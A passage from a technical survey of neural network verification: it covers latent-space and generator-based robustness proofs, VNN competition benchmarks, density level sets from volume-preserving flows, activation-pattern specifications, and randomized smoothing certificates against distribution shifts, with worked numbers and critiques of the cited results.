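Ladner and colleagues describe a competition benchmark based on this network, with latent values from −0.8 to 0.8. The specifications require the steering command to stay within a fixed margin of a simpler linear model. In 2026, nine tools settled all 60 instances, proving 59 and refuting one. SuperSimple, which uses bound propagation without branching, settled 15. Even with only four inputs, most of these proofs required splitting the problem.

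### Leaving the generator out of the proof

Verifying a generator along with the classifier becomes expensive as the generator grows. A more realistic generator is usually larger, so better images make the proof harder. Hanspal and Lomuscio avoid this by placing the latent space inside the classifier:

1. Divide the trained classifier into early layers F, which turn an image into a list of features, and a final part T, which turns the features into class scores.
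2. Train an invertible encoder E that turns the features into a code of the same length. Each code then corresponds to exactly one list of features.
3. Choose a set of codes, such as the line between the codes of two images.
4. Verify that T(E⁻¹(c)) gives the correct class for every code c in the set.

The proof in step 4 doesn't involve the early layers or a decoder. The method still trains a decoder, but only to shape the latent space and to turn counterexamples into images.

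They tested the method on photographs of celebrities. The classifier had to predict the same gender along the line between two codes that differed by a flip of the head. For a classifier with about 6,000 ReLUs, the results on 100 segments were:

| Method | Units in the proof | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small decoder | 5,000 | 61 | 39 | 0 |
| Deeper decoder | 27,000 | 64 | 29 | 7 |
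| ResNet18 decoder | 200,000 | 0 | 42 | 58 |
| Invertible encoder, late division | 64 | 99 | 1 | 0 |
| Invertible encoder, early division | 1,300 | 91 | 9 | 0 |

The largest decoder produced the most realistic images but led to no proofs. The average proof took between 0.4 and 2.7 seconds with the invertible encoder, 6.8 seconds with the small decoder and 22.3 seconds with the deeper one. Hanspal and Lomuscio also proved robustness on at least 92 of 100 segments for each of several larger classifiers, including versions of ResNet18 that recognised traffic signs from different angles.

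The proofs in the upper and lower rows cover different statements, so the figures 99 and 61 are not directly comparable. A proof with a decoder covers the images that the decoder produces, while a proof with the invertible encoder covers every image whose own code lies in the chosen set. For such an image, E⁻¹ recovers the features exactly and T gives the same scores as the full classifier, so decoder errors cannot affect the proof.

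It is difficult to know which images have codes in the set. The code of an intermediate view of a turning head would have to lie exactly on a line in a space of at least 32 dimensions. Hanspal and Lomuscio measured how far these codes lay from the line. Most of the distances were small, and different training made them smaller, but a small distance is not enough for a strict proof. A thicker set would include more real images but be much harder to verify. When they let all the coordinates of a 32-dimensional code vary at once, the largest radius they could verify was 0.01, and fewer than 10% of the attempts succeeded.

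Another concern is that the classifier's own early layers help define the set on which it is tested. Hanspal and Lomuscio reply that these layers and the encoder can be regarded together as an independent encoder, like the one in any other latent-space method. If two images have identical features after the early layers, the classifier's output must also be the same for both, so the proof can safely treat them as one point. This resolves the concern about soundness, but the set still changes with the classifier, so two classifiers that pass the test on the same pair of photographs may have passed it for different sets of images.

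Counterexamples are also harder to interpret, because the decoder is not an exact inverse of the encoder. When Hanspal and Lomuscio decoded their counterexamples, only 34% of the resulting face images made the full classifier fail, compared with 85% of the traffic sign images and 70% of the clothing images. A short gradient search from each false counterexample raised these shares to 100%, 92% and 96%. On the face images, the search typically needed about three steps, compared with 174 for a search from scratch.

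### The distribution-shift benchmark

Wu and colleagues' construction also became a standing benchmark in the verification competition, where the Marabou team proposed it as "Real-world distribution shifts". This is the sheared-digit benchmark mentioned earlier. Each of its 72 instances joins the generator to an MNIST classifier, and the time limit averages five minutes per instance.

The 2025 results come from Kaulen and colleagues, and the 2026 results from Ladner and colleagues. A dash means that year's results do not list the tool for this benchmark.

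| Tool | Proved, 2025 | Refuted, 2025 | Proved, 2026 | Refuted, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 65 | 7 | 64 | 8 |
| NeuralSAT | 65 | 7 | 64 | 8 |
| CORA | 65 | 7 | 64 | 8 |
| PyRAT | 64 | 7 | 64 | 8 |
| Vibecheck | – | – | 64 | 8 |
| N2V | – | – | 64 | 8 |
| SuperSimple | – | – | 53 | 8 |
| NNV | 50 | 4 | 49 | 8 |
| ACT | – | – | 64 | 1 |
| SobolBox | – | – | 0 | 8 |

Three tools settled every instance in 2025, and six did so in 2026. ACT also proved all 64 true specifications in 2026 but received penalties for incorrect or unsupported answers on seven of the eight false ones. Another entrant, Agate, proved nothing and received eight penalties.

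Sigmoids are no longer the obstacle they were for Wu and colleagues, at least in networks of this size. α,β-CROWN can now branch on curved units as well as on ReLUs. Splitting the sigmoid in the worked example at v = 2 gives the same lower lines as the refined bound and also tightens the upper lines. The benchmark has also become easy for the leading tools. On the last four instances with true specifications, α,β-CROWN took about 0.4 seconds each, while N2V took 49 to 131 seconds. SuperSimple proved 53 of the 64 true specifications without branching, so linear bounds alone were usually tight enough.

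These scores don't show how much shear the classifier can withstand, because the benchmark's description does not give the size of the latent ball. Almost any classifier would be easy to certify over a small enough ball.

The competition's benchmark with images of a vehicle ahead is a harder test of scale. A generator produces an image for a given distance, and a second network must recover that distance from the image. The benchmark's networks have between 500,000 and 68 million parameters, and some contain vision transformers, but each has only five inputs. In 2026, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each proved 8 of the 21 instances, refuted 12 and left one unsettled. Verifiers can therefore sometimes settle instances with large generators when the set of codes has few dimensions.

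## Proofs restricted to likely inputs

Most of the proofs described so far start from one input and cover altered versions of it. A model of the data also allows a broader claim, that a network behaves well on every input that is likely to occur. A proof for all possible inputs would usually fail because nearly all of them are meaningless. Nearly every possible 28×28 image, for example, is noise, which has no correct label. *VeriFlow* (Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner, 2026) therefore limits the proof to a density level set, the region in which a model of the data assigns a probability density above a chosen threshold. It describes this region in a form that existing verifiers accept.

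### Flows and their densities

The data model in VeriFlow is a flow, an invertible network F that turns a code z into an input x = F(z). The code has as many coordinates as the input, and every input has exactly one code, F⁻¹(x). Codes follow a simple base distribution with a known density, such as a normal distribution. The density at an input is then

p(x) = p_B(F⁻¹(x)) · |det J(x)|,

where p_B is the base density and J(x) is the matrix of derivatives of F⁻¹ at x. The determinant corrects for stretching. If F spreads the codes in a small region over four times the volume, their density falls to a quarter.

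Most flows stretch some regions more than others, which can change the order of the densities. Suppose two codes have base densities of 0.2 and 0.1. If F stretches the surroundings of the first code fourfold and leaves those of the second unchanged, the resulting inputs have densities of 0.05 and 0.1. The more likely code produces the less likely input, so a region of likely codes doesn't correspond to a region of likely inputs. Autoencoders have the same weakness because their training doesn't ensure that typical images have codes near the centre.

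VeriFlow avoids this by keeping the determinant constant. Every density then changes by the same factor, so points keep their order by density, and F maps each density level set of the base distribution exactly onto a density level set of the inputs.

The method builds F mainly from additive coupling layers. Such a layer leaves some coordinates unchanged and shifts the others by an amount that depends on the unchanged ones, for example

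x₁ = z₁, x₂ = z₂ + ReLU(z₁).

A coupling layer that adds ReLU(x₁) to x₂ shifts vertical slices of the plane without changing their area, so its determinant is 1. Subtracting ReLU(x₁) from x₂ inverts the layer. Between coupling layers, VeriFlow mixes the coordinates with invertible linear maps, whose determinants are also constant. All these parts are piecewise linear, so a verifier can process the flow like any other ReLU network. The flow has none of the curved units that made Wu and colleagues' generators difficult.

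### Choosing the radius

The base distribution determines the shape of the region of codes. For a normal distribution it is a Euclidean ball, which, as before, linear constraints can't describe exactly. Abu Zaid and colleagues prefer distributions whose density depends only on the 1-norm, the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates. The Laplace distribution is one of these. In two dimensions its density is ¼e^(−t) at every code with 1-norm t, and the codes with 1-norm up to t form a diamond of area 2t². Growing the diamond from t to t + dt adds an area of 4t dt, so the share of codes within radius r is the integral of te^(−t) from 0 to r:

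1 − (1 + r)e^(−r).

Solving for r gives the radius for any share:

| Share of the data, most typical first | Radius in the 1-norm |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.149 |
| 50% | 1.68 |
| 90% | 3.89 |
| 99% | 6.64 |

The two-unit classifier from the first section shows how a proof uses these radii. Suppose that the inputs of class A follow the flow

x₁ = z₁ + 3, x₂ = z₂ + ReLU(z₁) + 2.

Within radius 1.68, x₂ is at least 0.32 and x₁ + x₂ is at least 3.32. If x₁ ≥ x₂, then s = 2x₂ − 0.5 is at least 0.14. Otherwise, s = x₁ + x₂ − 0.5 is at least 2.82. The classifier is therefore right on the most typical half of class A. The proof works for any radius below 1.75, which covers 52% of the data. At 1.75, the region reaches (3, 0.25), where s is zero.

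Under this distribution, the classifier is right on 93% of class A. The proof covers only 52% because a level set grows in every direction at once and must stop at the first error it reaches. The share certified this way is therefore a lower bound on accuracy, and may be well below the true accuracy.

### What a constant determinant costs

Draxler, Wahl and colleagues (2024) prove in *On the Universality of Volume-Preserving and Coupling-Based Normalizing Flows* that a flow with a constant determinant and a normal base distribution cannot approximate every distribution. Such a flow also has exactly as many density peaks as its base. If the data form two clusters and the base has one peak, the flow leaves a thin bridge of high density between the clusters. For example, some people write a 7 with a crossbar and others without. A level set for all 7s may therefore include images between the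 two styles that nobody writes, and the verifier would have to cover these too.

Learning the distribution of the code's distance from the centre removes part of the limitation, as Draxler and colleagues suggest. VeriFlow learns this distribution and, in its verification experiments, uses a separate flow for each digit. On all 13 image collections compared, VeriFlow gave held-out images a higher likelihood than MACow, an earlier flow with a constant determinant.

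In high dimensions, the ball of most likely codes also contains very atypical ones. A 10×10 image has 100 coordinates, and the 1-norm of a Laplace code is usually near 100. The 1% of codes with the highest density fill a ball of radius 78, which includes a code with one coordinate at 78 and the rest at zero. In a randomly drawn code, the largest coordinate is only about 5. The flow was trained on almost no data near such corners and often produces nonsense there. An earlier version of *VeriFlow* (Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner, 2024) reported that solvers tend to return counterexamples from exactly these extreme points.

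Their remedy is a base distribution whose samples have a log-normally distributed 1-norm, with a median of 2.7 in any dimension. The radius for the most typical 1% falls to 0.85. A corner of the ball is then about 6 times as far out as the largest coordinate of a typical code, compared with 15 times for the Laplace distribution, so the problem is smaller but still there.

### Counterexamples and running times

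The 2024 version includes experiments on MNIST digits reduced to 10×10 pixels, with classifiers that were about 90% accurate. One specification required high confidence whenever the classifier answered "7" or "8", with confidence measured as the score of the chosen digit minus a tenth of the sum of the other scores. Without the flow, Marabou returned counterexamples that were pure noise. When Abu Zaid and colleagues limited the search to the most typical 1%, Marabou returned counterexamples that looked like a 7 and an 8, and only these recognisable digits give a developer a weakness to correct.

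To measure running times, they used a true specification: the classifier labels everything in part of the "0" region as 0. They compared Marabou with ERAN, a faster but incomplete tool based on bound propagation. Both finished within seconds on classifiers with up to 15 layers, although Marabou took up to 70 times as long. Enlarging the region had a much greater effect than adding layers. Marabou reached its 200-second limit on a region for which ERAN proved the specification in 20 milliseconds.

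Both tools had to prove the specification for only part of the most typical 1%. ERAN's method requires a type of region that includes boxes but not 1-norm balls in more than two dimensions, so the experiments used a part of the required type. A base distribution with box-shaped level sets would avoid this mismatch, but in early trials the flow then had difficulty fitting the data well.

### Whether the percentages are right

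A certificate for "the most typical half" depends on whether the region contains half of the data. Abu Zaid and colleagues check this by passing held-out images through F⁻¹ and comparing the 1-norms of their codes with the base distribution. For the digit 0, the share of images within a given radius differed from the expected share by at most 3.75 percentage points. Results for the other digits were similar, though some did not meet the acceptance criterion.

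An error of that size matters little for a region that should hold 50% of the data, since the true share would be between 46% and 54%. For a region that should hold 1%, the true share could be anywhere from 0% to almost 5%. The 2024 version also reports that the flows for 10×10 digits fitted worst at small radii, which are the radii used in the experiments on the most typical 1%. Adjusting the radius until the region contains the desired share of held-out images corrects the percentage, up to sampling error.

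Another test checks whether the directions of the codes match the base distribution, in which each coordinate is positive half of the time and all points with the same 1-norm are equally likely. The digit codes clearly failed, with only about half of the 784 coordinates passing the sign check. Abu Zaid and colleagues conclude that the level sets capture the likely images very well but probably also include some unrealistic ones, in parts of the ball where no data fall.

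That conclusion is plausible, but the tests don't establish it. A matching distribution of 1-norms shows that a region contains the right number of real images, but those images may not be the most typical ones. A flow could leave out some common ways of writing a 0, include rare ones instead, and still pass the tests.

### Robustness around every likely input

A norm-ball proof covers only one image. Abu Zaid and colleagues propose a single specification for all likely images. For every image x that the flow produces from a code in the level set, the classifier must give the same answer for x and any image x′ within a distance ε of x. If the level set contains a share q of the data, one proof gives every image in that share a certificate of radius ε. Because x′ does not have to be likely, the proof also covers small malicious changes.

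The specification works only for a region where the classifier gives a single answer. A connected region that contains both 4s and 9s also contains a boundary between the two answers, and images on opposite sides of that boundary can be arbitrarily close together. This is another reason each class needs its own flow.

They tested the idea on full-size images of the digit 0, with a small classifier. At a radius of 0.001, Marabou completed the combined proof in 3.7 seconds, about as long as 170 separate proofs with Marabou or 160 with α,β-CROWN. At a radius of 0.1, the specification was false, and the combined search took about as long as 23 separate searches with Marabou or 7 with α,β-CROWN.

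Those timings do not yet show a time saving on real data. Marabou behaved erratically with several networks in one specification, so Abu Zaid and colleagues replaced the level set with a small box near its centre that contained less than 1% of the set. They drew the images for the separate proofs from the same box and say the timings may be optimistic. Very few of the roughly 1,000 test images of each digit would lie in such a box, and the earlier experiments suggest that proof time would rise steeply for a larger region.

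At the time, α,β-CROWN could not accept a specification with this structure, but software support has since improved. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026), a new version of the standard specification language, allows several networks in one specification and gives access to their hidden layers. Ladner and colleagues report that every benchmark in the 2026 competition's regular track had a version in the new language and that the tools could handle most of them.

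### Regions defined by neuron activations

The classifier's own hidden units offer another way to describe likely inputs. Images of the same digit can differ greatly in their pixels but tend to switch on many of the same ReLUs. Geng, Le and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, extract an activation pattern for each class as follows:

1. Run all the training images of the class through the network and record which units are active.
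2. Choose a threshold δ, such as 0.99. If a unit is active on at least 99% of the images, the pattern requires it to be active. If it is active on at most 1%, the pattern requires it to be inactive.
3. Leave every other unit free.

The region consists of all inputs that follow the pattern, however far they are from any training image. In the two-unit network, the pattern "first unit active, second inactive" describes the wedge where x₁ + x₂ > 0 and x₁ ≤ x₂. The score there is x₁ + x₂ − 0.5, so it is at least 0.1 in the part of the wedge where both inputs are at least 0.3, and that part is unbounded. The pattern also makes verification easier, because the units it specifies are stable and need no branching.

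Lowering δ adds requirements and shrinks the region. The table shows how many MNIST test images followed the pattern of their own digit, for a network with four layers of 256 units. The last column counts the cases where an image followed the pattern of a different digit.

| δ | Images of 1 covered, of 1,135 | All digits covered, of 10,000 | Wrong digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1,124 | 9,749 | 208 |
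| 0.99 | 959 | 7,815 | 24 |
| 0.95 | 456 | 2,924 | 1 |
| 0.90 | 126 | 778 | 0 |

Coverage falls quickly because an image must meet every one of hundreds of requirements. For δ = 0.99, Marabou proved that the network labels every input that follows the digit-1 pattern as a 1. This proof covers 84% of the test images of that digit. Marabou also proved that no input can follow the patterns of two different digits. Neither statement held in general for δ = 1.

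The sequel, *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* by Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024), reports that norm balls around the training images cover no test images, even at a radius of 0.2. Two handwritten digits usually differ by more than that in at least one pixel. The comparison slightly understates what norm balls can do, because a verifier can also certify a ball around a new image when it arrives.

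The two certificates also guarantee different things. The pattern proof gives a guarantee for every input with the same pattern as a new image. It adds nothing for the new image itself, because running the network already reveals that image's label. A slightly altered copy of the image may not follow the pattern, and the proof then gives no guarantee for the copy. Pattern proofs can therefore cover a large share of unseen images without showing that the network is robust to small changes.

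Geng and colleagues also took seven false MNIST specifications from the 2021 competition and added the requirement that the altered image follow the pattern for δ = 0.99. All seven became provable at a radius of 0.05, and six at 0.3. The classifier was unchanged, but the added requirement excluded the counterexamples. An attacker could still use them unless the deployed system rejects images that don't follow the pattern. On CIFAR-10, with δ = 0.9 and a radius of 0.12, three of seven such specifications became provable, each against only one wrong class.

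### Removing unnecessary requirements

Many of the units in a pattern turn out not to matter for the proof. The 2024 sequel frees them one at a time, runs the verifier after each change, and restores the requirement if the proof fails. Every unit removed enlarges the region. A faster variant frees random groups of units, and another uses adversarial examples to estimate which units the proof needs. The results for the digit 0 were:

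| Method | Units in the pattern | Verifier runs | Test images covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pattern, δ = 0.99 | 751 | 1 | 71.5% |
| One unit at a time | 480 | 751 | 98.8% |
| Random groups | 532 | 33 | 93.0% |
| Adversarial examples | 618 | 15 | 81.3% |

For a small network that classifies breast tumours, the one-at-a-time method reduced the two patterns from 102 and 93 units to 31 and 32, and raised coverage of the test data from about 81% to 95%. The MNIST results for other digits deserve more caution because the published figures for this method on 2, 3 and 5, and on 7, 8 and 9, are identical to those for 0, 1 and 4, which suggests a copying error.

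Geng and colleagues also illustrate the method on ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions. In one slice of its input space, they look at the region where the right advice is a weak left turn. Norm balls around three reference points covered 4.2% of that region, while a pattern from the same three points covered 10.6%. A pattern extracted from the whole region and then reduced covered 32.4%, which still left more than two thirds of the region without a proof.

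Verification was infeasible for VGG-19, a large image classifier, so the patterns could only be tested. They rejected every adversarial example in the test. But the attacks were designed only to fool the classifier, and an attacker who knew about the patterns could also try to satisfy one.

### When the rare inputs are the dangerous ones

An obvious objection to all these proofs is that unlikely inputs can still be dangerous. If a region holds 99% of the data, a camera that processes a million images a day would meet about 10,000 outside it, and those might include an overturned lorry or a half-covered stop sign. Errors are also more likely outside the region, because a classifier learns little about situations that are rare in its training data. Even a low threshold may still exclude a rare class. If "wrong way" signs make up 0.5% of all traffic signs, a 99% region for all signs could leave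 out every "wrong way" sign. Using a separate flow for each class would prevent this.

Activation patterns have a similar bias. When δ is 0.99, a pattern still requires a unit's usual state even if a few unusual training images produce a different one, and those images then fall outside the region. The 22% of test images that the original MNIST patterns missed therefore probably include many of the oddly written digits.

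Abu Zaid and colleagues acknowledge that their method gives no guarantee for the whole input space. However, a specification can address some rare inputs directly by using a band of less typical codes, for example those between the 90% and 99% radii, and requiring different behaviour there, such as low confidence. The 2024 version describes a test of this kind for the digits 0 and 9, in which the verifier found badly formed digits that the classifier labelled with high confidence. The paper describes the region inconsistently, once as this 9% band and once as the most typical 1%, so the result is only weak evidence about the tail.

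Any specification for the tail also relies on the flow where it is least reliable, because the tail has the fewest training examples. *Generative Models and Statistical Validation* (2026) lists limited training data as one cause of errors in learned densities. If no training image shows an overturned lorry, no example supports the flow's estimate of how likely one is.

A better approach is to combine the proof with a check during use. For each new image, the system computes the code F⁻¹(x) and compares its 1-norm with the certified radius. If the norm exceeds the radius, the system hands the decision to a person or takes a safe default action. The proof covers every input that passes the check, so safety doesn't depend on dangerous inputs being unlikely, as long as the check rejects them. The system can check an activation pattern just as easily.

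Abu Zaid, Katzke and colleagues (2025), in *On Uniformly Scaling Flows*, provide some evidence that such a check can work. In three systems that detect defects in product photographs, they replaced the flows with ones that have a constant determinant, and detection improved consistently. However, those systems apply the flow to features from another network, not to pixels. Flows trained on pixels tend to learn low-level regularities such as texture, so an image of a dangerous situation with ordinary textures might pass as typical. Applying VeriFlow to features would help with detection, but the certified region would then contain features instead of images.

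The check is also useful only if most inputs pass it. That seems possible for the reduced MNIST patterns, which cover about 98% of test images, but not for a box that holds less than 1% of a level set. A distribution shift makes it harder for inputs to pass. If the flow's training data include only clear weather, foggy images may fall outside the region, and the system would then hand over most of its decisions in fog.

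## Statistical guarantees against shifts

The proofs described so far bound a network's output over a whole set of inputs, which takes too much computation for large networks. Statistical methods need only the network's outputs on random samples, so they work with networks of almost any size and design, but their guarantees are weaker or concern a different property.

### Three kinds of guarantee

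A proof can show that a road-sign classifier labels one photograph correctly at every brightness from 40% darker to 40% brighter. This guarantee holds for that photograph even if an attacker chooses the brightness.

Randomized smoothing certifies a different classifier, which takes a majority vote of the network's predictions on noisy copies of the photograph. The certificate also covers every brightness in the range, but it has a small stated chance, often 0.1%, of being wrong. That chance comes from estimating the vote by sampling, and is not the share of brightness levels that cause errors. Among 10,000 certified photographs, about ten certificates could be false.

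A population guarantee puts a lower bound, such as 80%, on accuracy over all photographs when they become brighter or darker by a limited average amount. The user can plan for a certain number of errors but can't tell which photographs will cause them, and the errors could all be on stop signs.

### The radius of a smoothed classifier

In its basic form, randomized smoothing adds independent normal noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel, classifies many noisy copies and returns the most common answer. Let pA be a lower bound on the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning class, and pB an upper bound for the runner-up. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved in 2019 that the vote stays the same for every change with a Euclidean size below

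R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a share p of the standard normal distribution lies. For example, if σ is 0.5, pA is 99.9% and pB is 0.1%, then Φ⁻¹ gives 3.09 and −3.09, and the radius is 0.25 × 6.18 = 1.55. If pA is instead 90% and pB is 10%, the radius is 0.64.

The proof uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result from statistical testing, to show that the network easiest to fool, given these probabilities, has a flat boundary between the two classes. In the example, this boundary lies 3.09 standard deviations from the input, a distance of 1.55. Moving the input onto the boundary gives each class half the votes. Any other network with the same probabilities can withstand at least as large a change.

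Because nobody can compute pA exactly, the method counts votes and uses a lower confidence limit on pA, which caps the radius. If all of 10,000 copies get the same class, the limit at 99.9% confidence is 99.93%, and the radius is 3.2σ. Ten times as many copies raise the cap only to 3.8σ. In use, the system must also take a vote on every new input, and it abstains when the vote counts of the two leading classes are too close.

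### Noise in the latent space

Adding noise to pixels certifies robustness within a Euclidean ball, which fits fog or camera movement as badly as other norm balls do. Wong and Kolter instead cover a learned perturbation set by adding the noise to the generator's latent code. For a clean image x, they repeatedly draw z from a normal distribution, generate an image from the code μ(x) + zσ(x) and classify it, then count how often the classifier predicts each class. The radius formula is unchanged, but the radius is now a distance in the latent space.

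Wong and Kolter tested this on the CIFAR-10 corruptions with 10,000 votes per image. About a quarter of the corrupted images have codes within a radius of 2.7, half within 3.9 and three quarters within 10.2. They chose three noise levels so that a unanimous vote would certify exactly these radii.

| Noise level | Standard accuracy | Accuracy on corrupted images | Certified at 2.7 | Certified at 3.9 | Certified at 10.2 |
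|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.84 | 93.8% | 92.5% | 34.7% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.22 | 94.0% | 92.6% | 66.1% | 15.3% | 0% |
| 3.19 | 86.7% | 84.7% | 86.7% | 39.4% | 0% |

The 86.7% at radius 2.7 may be a misprint, since it would mean every correctly classified image was certified. The two smaller radii leave out all the snow, frost and fog.

No image had a certificate at 10.2, although the highest noise level could in principle have reached it. Wong and Kolter suggest that the noise is too large for the generator. They put random codes about 23 from the centre of a set with radius 28, but the true distance is probably greater, because the decoder takes 500 latent coordinates and noise at level 3.19 would typically have a length of about 71. Most of the votes would then come from images outside the learned set.

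In the indoor lighting test, the network labels each pixel with a material, such as fabric or plastic. The smoothed network labelled 30.7% of pixels correctly under changed lighting, and 12.4% of pixels were both correct and certified within a radius of 7.35, a distance that covers the codes of half the lighting changes. The accuracy of an ordinary network trained under one neutral light fell from 37.2% to 14.9% when an attacker could choose any lighting in the full set.

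Unlike pixel smoothing certificates, these certificates may not apply to the vote a deployed system takes. They describe votes centred on a shifted code for the *clean* image, but a deployed system usually receives only the snowy image. Running the generator on that image would add more snow, so the system would take a different vote from the certified one unless two changes in succession always equal one change from the same generator. Wong and Kolter's training does not ensure this.

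### Noise on physical parameters

In *TSS*, a system presented in 2021, Li, Weber and colleagues call a transformation resolvable if applying it twice equals applying it once with another parameter. Brightening is an example, since brightening an image by 0.1 and then by 0.2 is the same as brightening it by 0.3. *TSS* adds random noise to the parameter. If a photograph is already 0.3 brighter, changing its brightness at random produces the same copies as applying random changes centred on 0.3 to the original. The deployed system can therefore take the certified vote without having the original.

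With brightness noise of level 0.2 and a 99.9% vote, the certified range is 0.62 in either direction. Changing all 150,528 values of a standard ImageNet photograph by 0.62 moves it a Euclidean distance of 240. The property fails if the camera clips bright pixels to white, because later darkening cannot restore them. The formula used by Li and colleagues does not include clipping.

The uniform haze from the earlier formula is also resolvable. Two layers with a density of 0.3 make one layer with a density of 0.51, because 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 of the original light remains. The quantity −ln(1 − h), where h is the density, adds up across layers. Neither this quantity nor the strength of a blur can be negative. For such changes, Li and colleagues find that exponential noise certifies a larger radius than normal noise. With a 99.9% vote, the radius is 6.2 standard deviations for exponential noise and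 3.1 for normal noise.

Rotation isn't resolvable, because interpolation makes two turns of 15 degrees slightly different from one turn of 30. TSS handles it in three steps:

1. Rotate the image by many evenly spaced angles, and use ordinary pixel noise to find a certified radius around each rotated image.
2. Bound the Euclidean distance from any rotated image to the nearest one in this list. A finer grid of angles and a Lipschitz constant give a guaranteed limit.
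3. If this limit is smaller than every certified radius, the certificate covers all angles in the range.

The finer grid takes little computation because the second step compares images without running the classifier. On CIFAR-10, TSS used 556 angles for the votes and 200 finer ones in each gap between them. It also stops voting once the radius is large enough. Rotation causes sudden jumps at the edges of the picture, so TSS blackens the area outside the largest centred circle.

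The table shows results for 500 photographs from ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 classes. The ordinary network had a standard accuracy of 74.4%. The last two columns give the share of these photographs each classifier still got right under the strongest attack tried.

| Change | TSS, certified | TSS, attacked | Ordinary network, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, ±40% | 70.0% | 70.4% | 18.4% |
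| Brightness and contrast, ±40% each | 61.4% | 68.4% | 0.0% |
| Gaussian blur, squared width up to 36 | 51.6% | 52.6% | 8.2% |
| Translation, up to 100 pixels | 50.0% | 69.2% | 46.2% |
| Rotation, ±30° | 30.4% | 37.8% | 37.0% |
| Scaling, ±30% | 26.4% | 36.4% | 49.8% |

For brightness and blur, the certificates are almost as strong as they could be. For scaling, the smoothed network, which the certificate requires, was less accurate under attack than the ordinary one. Li and colleagues attribute this to the accuracy that smoothing loses even on unaltered images. Certification took roughly 200 to 2,000 seconds per ImageNet photograph.

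Even so, no exact method in the earlier sections certified rotation at this scale.

### Noise that depends on the input

One noise level rarely suits every input. Heavy noise makes the vote unreliable for inputs near a class boundary, while light noise limits the certified radius for inputs far from any boundary. A natural remedy is to adapt the shape and size of the noise to each input.

A fixed shape causes no difficulty. If the noise has covariance Σ, the certificate covers every change δ with

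√(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ) ≤ ½(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Deterministic verifiers can also handle this kind of ellipsoid. *ANCER* (Eiras, Alfarra and colleagues, 2021) goes further and searches for the best noise for each test image. It gives every colour value its own noise level and maximises the ellipsoid's volume, while trying to keep inside it the largest ball that a single noise level could certify. The table shows the results for networks with standard noise training. The mean size is the geometric mean of the ellipsoid's half-axes, averaged over images, with wrong answers counted as zero.

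| Noise | CIFAR-10, certified at radius 0.5 | CIFAR-10, mean size | ImageNet, certified at radius 0.5 | ImageNet, mean size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same for all images | 51% | 0.72 | 56% | 1.10 |
| One level per image | 62% | 1.12 | 59% | 1.23 |
| Separate levels within each image | 77% | 1.77 | 70% | 1.98 |

These gains depend on choosing noise separately for each input, which the basic proof does not allow. The radius formula compares the votes at an input and at its altered copy under the same noise. If the altered copy gets its own noise, the formula no longer describes the vote there.

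This can fail badly in high dimensions. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the length of the noise is almost always close to 27.7 when σ = 0.5 and close to 24.9 when σ = 0.45. Suppose a network answers A when the noisy copy is more than 26.3 from the original image, and B otherwise. At the original image, with σ = 0.5, A wins more than 99.9% of the votes, and the formula gives a radius above 1.5. But if a nearly identical image gets σ = 0.45, B wins almost every vote.

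Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2021), in *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing*, prove that this is a general limit. When 99.9% of noisy samples vote for the same class, no certificate can cover an altered copy whose noise level is below 90.8% of the original's for MNIST, 95.3% for CIFAR-10 or 99.4% for images of ImageNet size. These limits apply even to a copy at distance zero, and copies further away need noise levels still closer to the original's. Súkeník and colleagues therefore consider the results of several methods that optimise noise for each input, including ANCER, untrustworthy.

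Eiras and colleagues acknowledge that optimising the noise for each input does not necessarily give a sound certificate for the whole system. To fix this, they store the regions the system has already certified in a memory. The system compares each new region with the stored ones, and the reported results count any overlap as an abstention. Each prediction takes more computation as the memory grows, and the answers can depend on the order in which the inputs arrive. This order also affects security, because if an attacker's altered image arrives before the original, the memory does not yet contain the original's region, which should protect against the alteration.

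Two other fixes keep the noise level the same or nearly the same for nearby inputs. One divides the input space into regions and fixes the noise level in each. In the other, Súkeník and colleagues let the noise level vary smoothly but limit the change in its logarithm to at most r per unit of distance. At a distance R from an input with noise level σ₀, the level must lie between σ₀e^(−rR) and σ₀e^(rR). They prove that checking these two extremes is enough to give a sound radius without a memory.

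In their experiments, r was 0.01 or 0.02, so the noise level could change by only 1% or 2% over a distance of 1. They gave more noise to images far from their 20 nearest training images. This certified more images than constant noise when the base noise level was 0.12 or 0.25, but generally fewer at 0.5. Standard accuracy did not change significantly. Numerical problems prevented them from using ImageNet. They conclude that input-dependent noise probably has limited potential. Any method that fits an ellipsoid to each input, as *Randomized Manifold Smoothing* does, needs a proof that accounts for the change in noise between neighbouring inputs.

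### Accuracy over a shifted population

*Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues, 2022) bounds a classifier's accuracy over a population instead of certifying single images. It measures the shift by its Wasserstein distance, the smallest average change that turns the images of the old population into those of the new one. Because this is an average, some images may change a lot and others not at all.

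Their classifier applies one random transformation to each input and answers once, without a vote. If the noise is normal with level σ and the Wasserstein distance is at most ε, then

new accuracy ≥ old accuracy − [2Φ(ε/(2σ)) − 1].

The proof starts with a single image shifted by a distance d. The distributions of the randomized original and shifted images overlap, and the probability of a correct answer can change by at most the part that doesn't overlap, which is 2Φ(d/(2σ)) − 1. This bound rises ever more slowly as d grows, so the average loss in accuracy over the population is at most the bound at the average distance.

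For colour shifts, the parameters are exponents of 2 for red, green and blue, so a value of 0.2 for red strengthens it by 15% relative to the other colours. If the noise level is 0.8, the original accuracy is 90% and every image shifts by 0.2, accuracy falls by at most 10 percentage points, to 80%. The same bound holds if a tenth of the images shift by 2 and the rest don't change, but accuracy on that tenth could fall from 90% to 11%.

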